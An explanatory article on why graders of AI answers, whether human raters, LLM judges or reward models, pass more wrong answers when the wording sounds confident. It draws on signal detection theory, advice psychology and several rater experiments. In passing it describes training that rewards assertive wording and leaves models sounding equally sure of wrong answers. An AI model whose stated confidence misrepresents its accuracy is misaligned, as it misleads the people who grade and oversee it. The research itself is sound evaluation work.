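# How expressed certainty and missing hedges lead graders to accept wrong AI answers

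## What is expressed certainty, and what does it mean for it to sway a grader?

Expressed certainty is how confident a statement's wording sounds, whether or not the statement is true. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer in ordinary prose, so each answer conveys some degree of confidence or doubt. For example, the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila, but a model could answer "I'm certain it's Luganville", "It's Luganville", or "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Luganville". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used this wrong answer in an experiment on how people interpret such wording. A grader should mark all three versions wrong because they name the same wrong city. If a grader accepts the first and rejects the last, the expressed certainty has swayed them, since only the wording differs.

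"I'm certain" is a strengthener, which raises the speaker's commitment to the claim. "I'm not sure, but maybe" is a hedge, which lowers it (Zhou and colleagues call it a weakener). "It's Luganville" is a plain statement with neither, although people tend to rely on plain statements about as readily as on strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues counted 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges among the phrases that language models produced, but some phrases fell in between, and participants differed widely over whether to rely on those. An editor can remove a hedge without adding a strengthener, so a comparison of "confident" with "cautious" text may mix two changes. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, therefore varied hedges and strengtheners separately.

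One could reasonably object to treating the hedged answer as equally wrong. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, describe an assertion as an act that commits the speaker to the world being as the sentence states. Van Elswyk, in *Hedged testimony*, argues that a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and changes what a hearer may reasonably believe on the speaker's word. On that view, "maybe it's Luganville" is a smaller fault than "I'm certain it's Luganville", and a critic might fairly judge the speaker less harshly. Grading for correctness usually ignores this difference. Under the typical scoring rules that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) use in *Wrong with Confidence*, a reply that declines or only asks for clarification counts as an abstention, neither right nor wrong, but a reply that commits to a candidate answer is marked on its content. "Maybe it's Luganville"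 is therefore marked wrong despite the hedge.

Assertiveness is how confident a text sounds as a whole, as rated by readers or a model. A longer answer may contain both hedged and emphatic sentences. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group rate assertiveness from 1 to 5 while other groups judged quality and looked for errors, which kept impressions of tone separate from judgements of accuracy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prompted a model to score assertiveness from 0 to 1, with "almost certain" above "very good chance", and checked the scores against human ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructed its scoring models to judge only the wording and ignore any background knowledge about the claim. Otherwise, a model might rate a sentence as less confident merely because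 it identifies the claim as false.

Verbalized confidence is a narrower term for the confidence that a model states in its answer, either in words ("I am not confident in the answer") or as a number ("80% confidence"). In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) distinguish the certainty that the text conveys from internal certainty, the probability that the model assigns to an output. Users rarely see that probability, so they have to rely on the wording, which may not match it.

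### Who grades AI answers

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a person or a language model has to read free-text ones. Human graders, or raters, are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade answers.

Grades are also used in training. In a common procedure, developers train a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on human instructions. They show raters pairs of answers and record which one each rater prefers. They use these preferences to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters who favor confident prose distort benchmark results. In training, their preferences can lead the reward model to score such prose higher, and so lead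 the next language model to write more confidently.

Raters, judges and reward models are all graders, and they work in several formats. In pointwise grading, the grader sees one answer and either calls it right or wrong or gives it a score. In pairwise grading, the grader chooses between two answers, and the wrong one may sound more certain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark, includes a pair of answers about the first prime number above 50. The right answer, 53, comes with "I'm not sure", and the wrong answer, 51, comes "with a high degree of certainty". A grader that can check whether 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17) can choose correctly without relying on either phrase.

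In either format, grading can be reference-guided, which means the grader is shown the correct answer. An attentive person who can see "Port Vila" on the screen has little reason to care how sure the model sounded about Luganville, though EMBER's judges reacted to hedges even with a reference. Without a reference, the grader must rely on its own knowledge, a search, or how the answer reads. Hosking and colleagues point out that raters look for shortcuts, and that fluency takes much less effort to judge than factual accuracy. How confident an answer sounds is another obvious shortcut.

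### Leniency and the ability to tell right from wrong

A rater who accepts more wrong answers when they sound confident may have become more willing to accept answers of every kind, or may find confident wrong answers harder to distinguish from right ones. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell which has happened. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the distinction with juries, explaining that instructions about reasonable doubt affect how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

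For a grader, the thing to detect is a wrong answer. A hit is a wrong answer that the grader flags as wrong, and a false alarm is a right answer that the grader flags as wrong. The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the grader flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

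d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here "hits" is the share of wrong answers the grader flags, and "false alarms" is the share of right answers it flags. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right answers give. If d′ is zero, the grader cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging an answer, relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means a more lenient grader.

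To illustrate the two measures, suppose a grader flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones when the answers are plain statements. The table shows two ways the same grader might respond to confident wording. Its last column assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Invented case | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
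| Plain wording | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Confident wording, first possibility | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Confident wording, second possibility | 40% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% |

In both confident cases the grader misses 60% of the wrong answers, up from 40%. When false alarms fall to 10%, d′ barely changes, because the grader has become more lenient towards all answers but tells right from wrong about as well as before. When false alarms stay at 20%, d′ falls by nearly half, because the grader misses more wrong answers while flagging just as many right ones. The criterion rises here too, since the grader flags fewer answers in total, but leniency explains only part of the change.

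The share of correct verdicts falls whether a grader has become more lenient or has lost sensitivity, so neither that figure nor the hit rate could distinguish the two on its own. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) argues that language models in general can discriminate equally well but have very different criteria, and then need different corrections. Stricter instructions may restore a lenient grader to its old threshold, but with a grader that has lost sensitivity they only exchange misses for false alarms.

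Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied these measures to 14 judges that check answers against images. They kept each answer fixed and added a plausible explanation in its favour. When the explanation was an ordinary justification, the judges flagged 29.7% of wrong answers on average, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. The criterion moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, while average sensitivity showed no clear change. (Cai and colleagues treat right answers as the signal, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.) Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because flagging fewer right answers offset most of the loss from missing more wrong ones. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording, since an explanation adds content as well as tone, but it does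 show that accuracy can stay nearly stable while a grader catches far fewer errors.

d′ is independent of a grader's leniency only if the impressions from right and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. Researchers can test it with graded ratings, but not with simple right-or-wrong verdicts. Small samples are also a problem, because a grader that flags none of 20 right answers has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is minus infinity. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of wrong and right answers, before calculating the rates.

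In pairwise grading, the grader compares two answers with each other instead of judging one against a threshold, so there is no criterion. If the grader has no prior leaning towards either option, the share of correct choices measures sensitivity directly. Under the equal-spread assumption, the invented grader's d′ of 1.1 corresponds to picking the right answer from about 78% of pairs, and a d′ of 0.6 to about 66%. Wording influences the grader if accuracy depends on which answer contains the strengthener or the hedge.

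### When a hedge carries information

A model that opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but" hedges its right and wrong answers alike. This uniform hedging doesn't help a grader decide which answers to doubt. A grader that reacts to it may flag more answers as wrong, whether or not they are, which lowers its leniency. Or it may react unevenly, such as by rejecting hedged answers on unfamiliar subjects and accepting them on familiar ones, which adds errors and lowers d′. Uniform hedging could still improve a rater's verdicts by prompting the rater to look answers up, but the improvement would come from the lookup.

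Hedging is informative when it falls more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The invented grader that only grew more lenient shows how much the placement of wording matters. Suppose a model words its right answers confidently and its wrong answers plainly. The grader then flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and d′ over the whole set is about 1.5. If the model instead words its wrong answers confidently and its right answers plainly, the grader flags 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and d′ drops to about 0.6, even though the grader reacts to tone in the same way.

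Unprompted hedges can be an informative but weak sign that an answer is wrong. Sadi and colleagues asked five models factual questions without requesting any statement of confidence, and found hedges in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. A grader that flagged every hedged answer and passed all the others would miss about three-quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

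Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model marks a hundred answers "80% sure" and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. (Ghafouri and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the match between a model's wording and its internal certainty.) A model that is right 60% of the time and marks every answer "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help a grader choose which answers to check. Constant high confidence is equally unhelpful, and usually miscalibrated as well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was near the maximum, averaging 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

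This makes experiments on graders harder to interpret. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers often add the same hedge to right and wrong answers. The hedge then doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so a grader that marks hedged answers down is making a mistake. But it may be applying a habit that has some basis elsewhere, since 64% of the hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were wrong. Other experiments tie hedges to errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) placed them exactly on a system's wrong turns in one condition and wherever the system was unsure in another.

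## Is confidence a good guide to whether an answer is right?

A grader who knows nothing about Vanuatu can judge an answer about it only by its wording. In ordinary conversation, wording is some guide to accuracy, because people tend to sound surer about things they know. Inferring knowledge from confidence is a mental shortcut that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. The classic experiments on it, which used human advisers and witnesses, show that people take this shortcut but rely on it less when they can see how often the speaker is right.

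### Preferring the surer adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. A press release from Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, describes experiments of this kind with 24 stocks, in which two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

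The second and third experiments examined the reasons. Students thought the more confident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed the adviser had made. Stone said in the release that people draw these conclusions "even when that is not the case". Confidence therefore changed how students read the adviser's record, as well as filling a gap in the evidence.

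A more charitable explanation is that an adviser who gives extreme probabilities separates good stocks from bad ones more sharply, which is convenient for someone deciding whether to buy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, credit this point to Keren and Teigen and add that it applies most to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a stock rises. This could explain why students liked the extreme adviser, but not why they overestimated what the adviser had got right.

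The habit also varies from person to person, though researchers disagree about how. Price and Stone found signs that students who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") leaned more towards the extreme adviser. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Both results may hold, because enjoying thought is a different trait from questioning one's first impression. Palmeira and Heath's effect disappeared when the situation left little room for uncertainty, which may limit how far it extends to factual questions, where a knowledgeable speaker could be sure.

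### When the listener can check

Confidence can also count against a speaker. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, showed in two experiments that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In the second, 103 participants judged two witnesses, one confident and one unsure, who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. According to *The Psychologist*, participants first found the confident witness more credible, but found the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day.

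The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it changed the participants' minds because it showed how each witness used confident language. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded from later experiments of this type that people assume a speaker's confidence indicates accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration, and then rely on that evidence instead.

The stock-picking students, however, kept preferring the overconfident adviser even though they had some evidence about accuracy. Sah and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how easily people could compare confidence with accuracy, and designed two studies to test this. In the first, 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each estimate, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and stated how confident they were in it, and participants could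 then revise their estimate. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident advisers 30%. Within each group, half the advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and half were wrong about all five, so confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Participants learned the true weight each time.

With that information, participants penalized misplaced confidence. Among advisers who had been wrong, the confident ones received an average credibility rating of 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident ones. Among those who had been right, the confident ones were rated slightly higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67.

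In the second study, 377 participants did a similar task with five photographs. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A score of 1 means the participant adopted the advice completely.

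| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Moved by confident adviser | Moved by unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale, all participants | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| For sale, participant bought none | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| For sale, participant bought some | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The difference in the free condition was too small to distinguish from chance. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much further, and they followed wrong advisers (0.79) as far as right ones (0.77). They were roughly in the position of a rater grading answers on an unfamiliar subject without a reference. Their reliance on confidence was understandable, because an adviser who claims 30% confidence is asking for less weight than one who claims 95%, and participants could not find out that these figures were uninformative.

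Confidence also discouraged checking. When feedback was for sale, 53% of participants with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. This habit persists because people who rarely check confident claims rarely learn how often they are false. The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence than the rest of the table because participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

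Even without feedback, participants didn't trust confidence completely. They rated the credibility of confident advisers at 3.54 on average, well below the 4.41 they gave when free feedback showed that confident advisers were right. But they moved their estimates about as far towards a confident, accurate adviser without feedback (0.89) as with it (0.84). Asking raters how much they trust confident answers could therefore understate how much those answers influence their verdicts.

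### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the outcome

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people rated advisers lower for doubting their own judgment but not for describing an event as uncertain. Its 11 studies had 4,806 participants, who mostly forecast events such as baseball and basketball games after receiving advice. In the sports studies, the advice came from betting markets and was objectively good. Advisers who began with "I am not sure but" got worse ratings than those who didn't. Stating a numerical chance, such as a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs would win, did not lower advisers' ratings. Participants rated that advice higher than the flat statement that the Cubs would win, and in their own forecasts they followed uncertain advice no less often than certain advice.

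The pattern held when participants chose between two advisers. In one comparison, 82.4% chose the adviser who gave an approximate chance over the one who made a flat prediction. When the advisers swapped roles, 83.8% chose the one who gave an approximate chance. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested numerical forecasts with and without a confidence interval (a range around the estimate). In all but one of the studies, participants leaned towards using the adviser's forecast over their own more often when the adviser included an interval.

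These results are compatible with the preference for overconfident stock-pickers. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and students favored the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons found that uncertain advice became more appealing as the adviser's stated probability rose. People seem to like high probabilities but not to need 100%. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who prepares population projections for local councils, suggests that claiming complete certainty about such an event may not be credible.

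That is less reassuring for language models than it might seem. A ball game is undecided when the adviser speaks, so giving a percentage chance shows that the adviser understands the game. But the capital of Vanuatu is a settled fact, so saying "there is a 57% chance that it's Port Vila" mainly shows that the speaker doesn't know. Models also tend to hedge in the wording participants disliked. "I'm not sure, but" is a common opening, and Gaertig and Simmons found that "probably" lowered ratings too, even though it expresses doubt about the outcome.

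### How far wording should move a grader

None of these experiments shows that attending to confidence is a mistake in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount of attention it deserves:

odds after reading the wording = odds before × (share of right answers with that wording ÷ share of wrong answers with that wording)

A phrase's likelihood ratio is how often it appears in right answers divided by how often it appears in wrong ones. Multiplying the odds that an answer is right (the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the phrase. Suppose a model writes "I'm certain" in 30% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 2, so a grader who thought an answer 50% likely to be right, which is odds of 1, should now put the odds at 2, or about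 67%. If the phrase appears in 30% of both, the ratio is 1 and the grader should ignore it. A phrase that appears in 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones is also nearly worthless as evidence.

The grader's odds that an answer is right, before considering its wording, reflect everything else the grader knows. If the grader has already ruled the answer out, those odds are close to zero, and doubling them makes almost no difference. Wording should matter most when the grader can't otherwise decide, but even then the grader can easily give it too much weight. For example, a model may sound surer on familiar topics, and a grader who has already raised the odds because the topic is familiar may count familiarity twice. The relevant ratio is how often right answers sound confident compared with wrong answers that otherwise seem equally plausible to the grader.

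The ratio also varies by speaker. When a confident witness turns out to be wrong, the listener learns that this witness uses confident language for false claims as well as true ones, which lowers the ratio. A doubtful witness's error is consistent with the doubt they expressed. The reversal that Tenney and colleagues observed is therefore in a reasonable direction, although one error is weak evidence of how someone usually speaks. A rater who sees unlabelled answers from several models can't learn how each one uses confident language, so they have to rely on a general expectation.

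People's confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) report an earlier experiment in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy within each person's answers averaged 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They caution that the figure may not apply to eyewitnesses, who face more complex events and more stress. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, a 2013 review of memory research, calls confidence "a useful but imperfect indicator of truth" and notes that nearly all research on the topic finds that people are sometimes confident but wrong.

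Incentives can further weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate, so they gain by sounding sure of everything. Training that rewards a language model for assertive wording would have a similar effect, because its wrong answers would sound as sure as its right ones.

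### Whether AI wording tracks the truth

The same calculation works for language models if we know how often right and wrong answers contain a strengthener or a hedge. Zhou and colleagues measured this for nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked the models 284 four-option questions using 49 prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

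Strengthened and hedged wording both gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but neither was reliable enough to replace checking. A grader who passed every strengthened answer would have been wrong nearly half the time. Hedged answers were still right more often than chance, so the models often had some relevant information when they hedged.

Calculating a likelihood ratio from these percentages also requires the overall accuracy, which can be derived from other published figures. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers, and 47% of those answers were wrong, so about 9% of all answers were both strengthened and wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that such answers made up 17% of all wrong ones, which implies that about 55% of all answers were wrong and about 45% were right. The table compares the resulting ratios with those from the unprompted answers that Sadi and colleagues collected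 from five models in 2026. Its last column assumes the grader was undecided before reading the wording.

| Wording | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener, 2023 models (Zhou and colleagues) | 24% | 17% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Hedge, 2023 models (Zhou and colleagues) | 10% | 17% | 0.6 | 37% |
| Hedge, unprompted (Sadi and colleagues) | 11.1% | 24.7% | 0.45 | 31% |
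| No hedge, unprompted (Sadi and colleagues) | 88.9% | 75.3% | 1.2 | 54% |

The ratios for the 2023 models are approximate. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the ratio for strengtheners could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6. The ratios also pool nine models of different ability. Two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more often than they used strengtheners. If they also made more mistakes, part of the gap between 53% and 32% comes from differences between models, and a grader who reads only one model's answers would get less help from its wording.

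All four ratios point in the direction the confidence heuristic assumes, but they justify only small adjustments. If a grader passes any answer that seems more than 50% likely to be right, a strengthener with a ratio of 1.4 should change a fail to a pass only for answers the grader had put between about 42% and 50%. The absence of a hedge, with a ratio of 1.2, should do so only for answers between about 46% and 50%. A hedge deserves more weight, since its ratio of 0.45 should change a pass to a fail for answers the grader had put between 50% and about 69%.

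The asymmetry arises because most answers contain no hedge, whether they are right or wrong. Hedges are rare and concentrated among wrong answers, so a hedge can be useful evidence of an error, but its absence does little to rule one out. A grader who treats unhedged prose as a sign of knowledge is relying on the weakest signal in the table.

### Whether the words match the model's own confidence

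A model's wording can mislead a grader in two ways. The model may be internally confident about something false, so a confident sentence accurately reports its confidence but still misleads the grader. Or the wording may misreport the model's internal confidence, as when it writes "it's Luganville" but would name a different city on the next attempt. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call the match between expressed and internal confidence faithful calibration, and the match between confidence and accuracy factual calibration. A model can have either kind of calibration without the other.

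Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If 2 of 10 new responses contradict a sentence, they put the model's confidence in that sentence at 0.8. This method measures how stable an answer is, so it doesn't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used this estimate to test 13 models on 11 datasets. The test was forgiving because it required only that a model use each phrase consistently, even if people use it differently. If a model consistently used "perhaps" when it was fairly confident, a reader could still learn what it meant by the word. For each model and dataset, Liu and Cohan averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences containing a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted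 the confidence of new sentences with the same phrase.

Within a dataset, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of internal confidence, with average errors from 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied each phrase's average confidence to a different dataset, errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, the confidence behind a phrase was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Perhaps" therefore tended to come with more internal confidence in an easy subject than in a hard one, so a grader can't translate the word into a probability without knowing how hard the subject is for that model.

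Different phrases also had very similar average confidence levels within each dataset, even though confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models ranked the phrases in a consistent order, but much of that consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a better guide to internal confidence than the choice between "I think" and "perhaps".

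Part of the trouble is that models are unreliable at putting probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested this step separately by supplying the probabilities. Nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, read 100 numbers representing another system's prediction and described its likelihood using a fixed list that ran from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". They also described how certain the prediction was. When given the same inputs ten times, the models mostly repeated their choices, but those choices often broke the order of the underlying numbers, so a higher probability could receive a weaker word. They did worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the summary statistics, which removed the need to calculate, didn't fix the problem. The test didn't use the models' own confidence, but a model that can't put a supplied probability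 into words is unlikely to do better when it also has to estimate the probability.

Training can make a model's wording better match its internal confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and attach a confidence score to every sentence. They rewarded scores that agreed with the confidence estimated from repeated sampling, as well as correct answers and factual calibration. The model also predicted how well its scores would agree with the sampling estimates. Among answers with better-than-average agreement, training gave up to twice the weight to those where this prediction was accurate. Another language model then rewrote the answers, turning the scores into suitable hedges.

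Across ten tasks, they report better faithful calibration than any earlier method, with gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human evaluators who judged qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness preferred the resulting wording over that of the strongest alternative an average of 96% of the time. These preferences don't show whether the hedges help anyone spot a wrong answer.

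Liu, Caciularu and colleagues claim only that their method preserves factual calibration, which earlier methods did not. They included a separate reward for it because making a model's confidence more faithful can make it a less accurate guide to the truth. For example, if a model wrongly names Luganville in every sample, its measured confidence in Luganville is complete, and a reward for faithfulness alone would favor "I'm certain it's Luganville".

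## Do human raters miss more errors in confidently worded answers?

Confident wording is only weak evidence that a model is right, so it should change few of a rater's verdicts. In two of three experiments, raters flagged fewer errors when the text sounded confident. In the third, words that strengthened or hedged a claim made almost no difference, but those raters could see the correct answer, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

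### Fewer flags on outputs with more errors

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Most requests included a hidden instruction about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic well. Another was to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third was to use simple language, and a fourth was to use complex language.

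Online raters, who couldn't see the instructions, checked the models' 1,500 outputs for factual errors, inconsistencies with the request (such as a summary that changes a detail of the article) and five other faults. The researchers then checked 300 outputs for each type of error to estimate the true rates. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

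| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, but raters flagged them less than a third as often. If every flag was justified, raters caught 57% of the factually wrong outputs in the cautious group, 21% in the group with no instruction, and 9% in the assertive group. Some flags were probably mistaken, so the real shares are likely lower.

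These raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of fault.

The instructions about complexity also changed how the outputs read, but raters flagged factual errors at much the same rate in simple and complex language (5.1% and 4.4%). So a change of style doesn't automatically change how many factual errors raters report, and assertiveness seems to matter more than complexity.

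### How much of the gap is due to tone

The hidden instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it. One model normally gave a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin, but under the cautious instruction it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described regular gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down may be reacting to its content. Cautious outputs were also shorter, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that these outputs contained fewer errors because they made fewer claims. Length could also have affected the raters, who reported more factual errors in both short and long outputs than in medium-length ones.

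The groups also differed in refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs with no instruction to 24% with the cautious one. Removing refusals makes the remaining outputs easier to interpret, but it limits the cautious group to requests the models still attempted. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with the refusals included.

The researchers' own checks are an unreliable measure of the truth. They knew what they expected to find and could tell how assertive each answer was, so they may have searched the assertive outputs harder for errors. They describe their annotations as not strictly unbiased. The samples are also small. The 300 outputs were spread over five conditions, or about 60 each, and the published percentages fit roughly 14 wrong outputs out of 57 in the assertive group and 6 out of 48 in the cautious group. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

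The finding about tone doesn't depend on that difference in true error rates, though. If the rates had been equal, the raters would still have flagged the assertive outputs less than a third as often as the cautious ones. For their flags to reflect the errors accurately, the cautious outputs would have needed about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, but the researchers' checks suggest that the assertive outputs had more.

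The size of the effect is less certain, partly because of how Hosking and colleagues combined the verdicts. Several raters checked each output, and the majority verdict counted, with a tie treated as half an error. Suppose four raters each independently catch 30% of errors. Their combined rate is then only 22%. If confident wording cuts each rater's rate to 20%, the combined rate falls to 10%. The published figures would then show a drop of more than half, although each rater's rate fell by only a third.

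The raters may not have been judging facts alone. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different request. Raters marked these responses as less factual, although the instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their answers to specific questions. If so, raters added some of the extra flags on cautious outputs because they disliked the answer rather than because they doubted its facts.

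Raters preferred more assertive outputs. Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish which causes which. A thorough, correct recipe probably sounds more assertive than an apology, and it also deserves a higher score.

### The same reasoning in three tones

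An experiment that changes only a few words avoids most of these problems. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, revised 2026), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 people to judge one item each. Each item showed an image and a short description of an everyday situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally wrong. The verdict either matched or contradicted the majority opinion recorded in the dataset.

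The researchers had GPT-4 write sound chains of reasoning, then damaged most of them in one of three ways. An omission removed a necessary step. A contradiction made one step conflict with another. A hallucination added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. GPT-4 produced each chain in three tones by inserting different words. The confident version used words such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", the hedged one "might" and "perhaps", and the neutral one "likely" and "suggests". The tones differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

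Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

| Tone | Verdict matched majority: flagged an error | Agreement | Trust | Verdict contradicted majority: flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
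| Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

Confident wording reduced flagging by 7 points when the verdict matched the majority view and by 10 when it didn't. The revised analysis, which allows for some scenarios being harder than others, gives a log-odds coefficient of −0.49 for confident tone, meaning that confident wording multiplied the odds of flagging by about 0.61. If half of readers would flag a chain in neutral wording, about 38% would flag the confident version.

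The estimate is imprecise because each person judged only one chain. With the tones spread evenly, each tone had about 267 readers. Based on a rough calculation from the raw percentages, the drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 17 points.

Hedged chains received about as many flags as neutral ones, so hedging did not make readers more suspicious. But the neutral chains already contained mild hedges like "likely". The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding strong confidence to slightly tentative reasoning, but can't show the effect of removing every hedge without adding confident wording.

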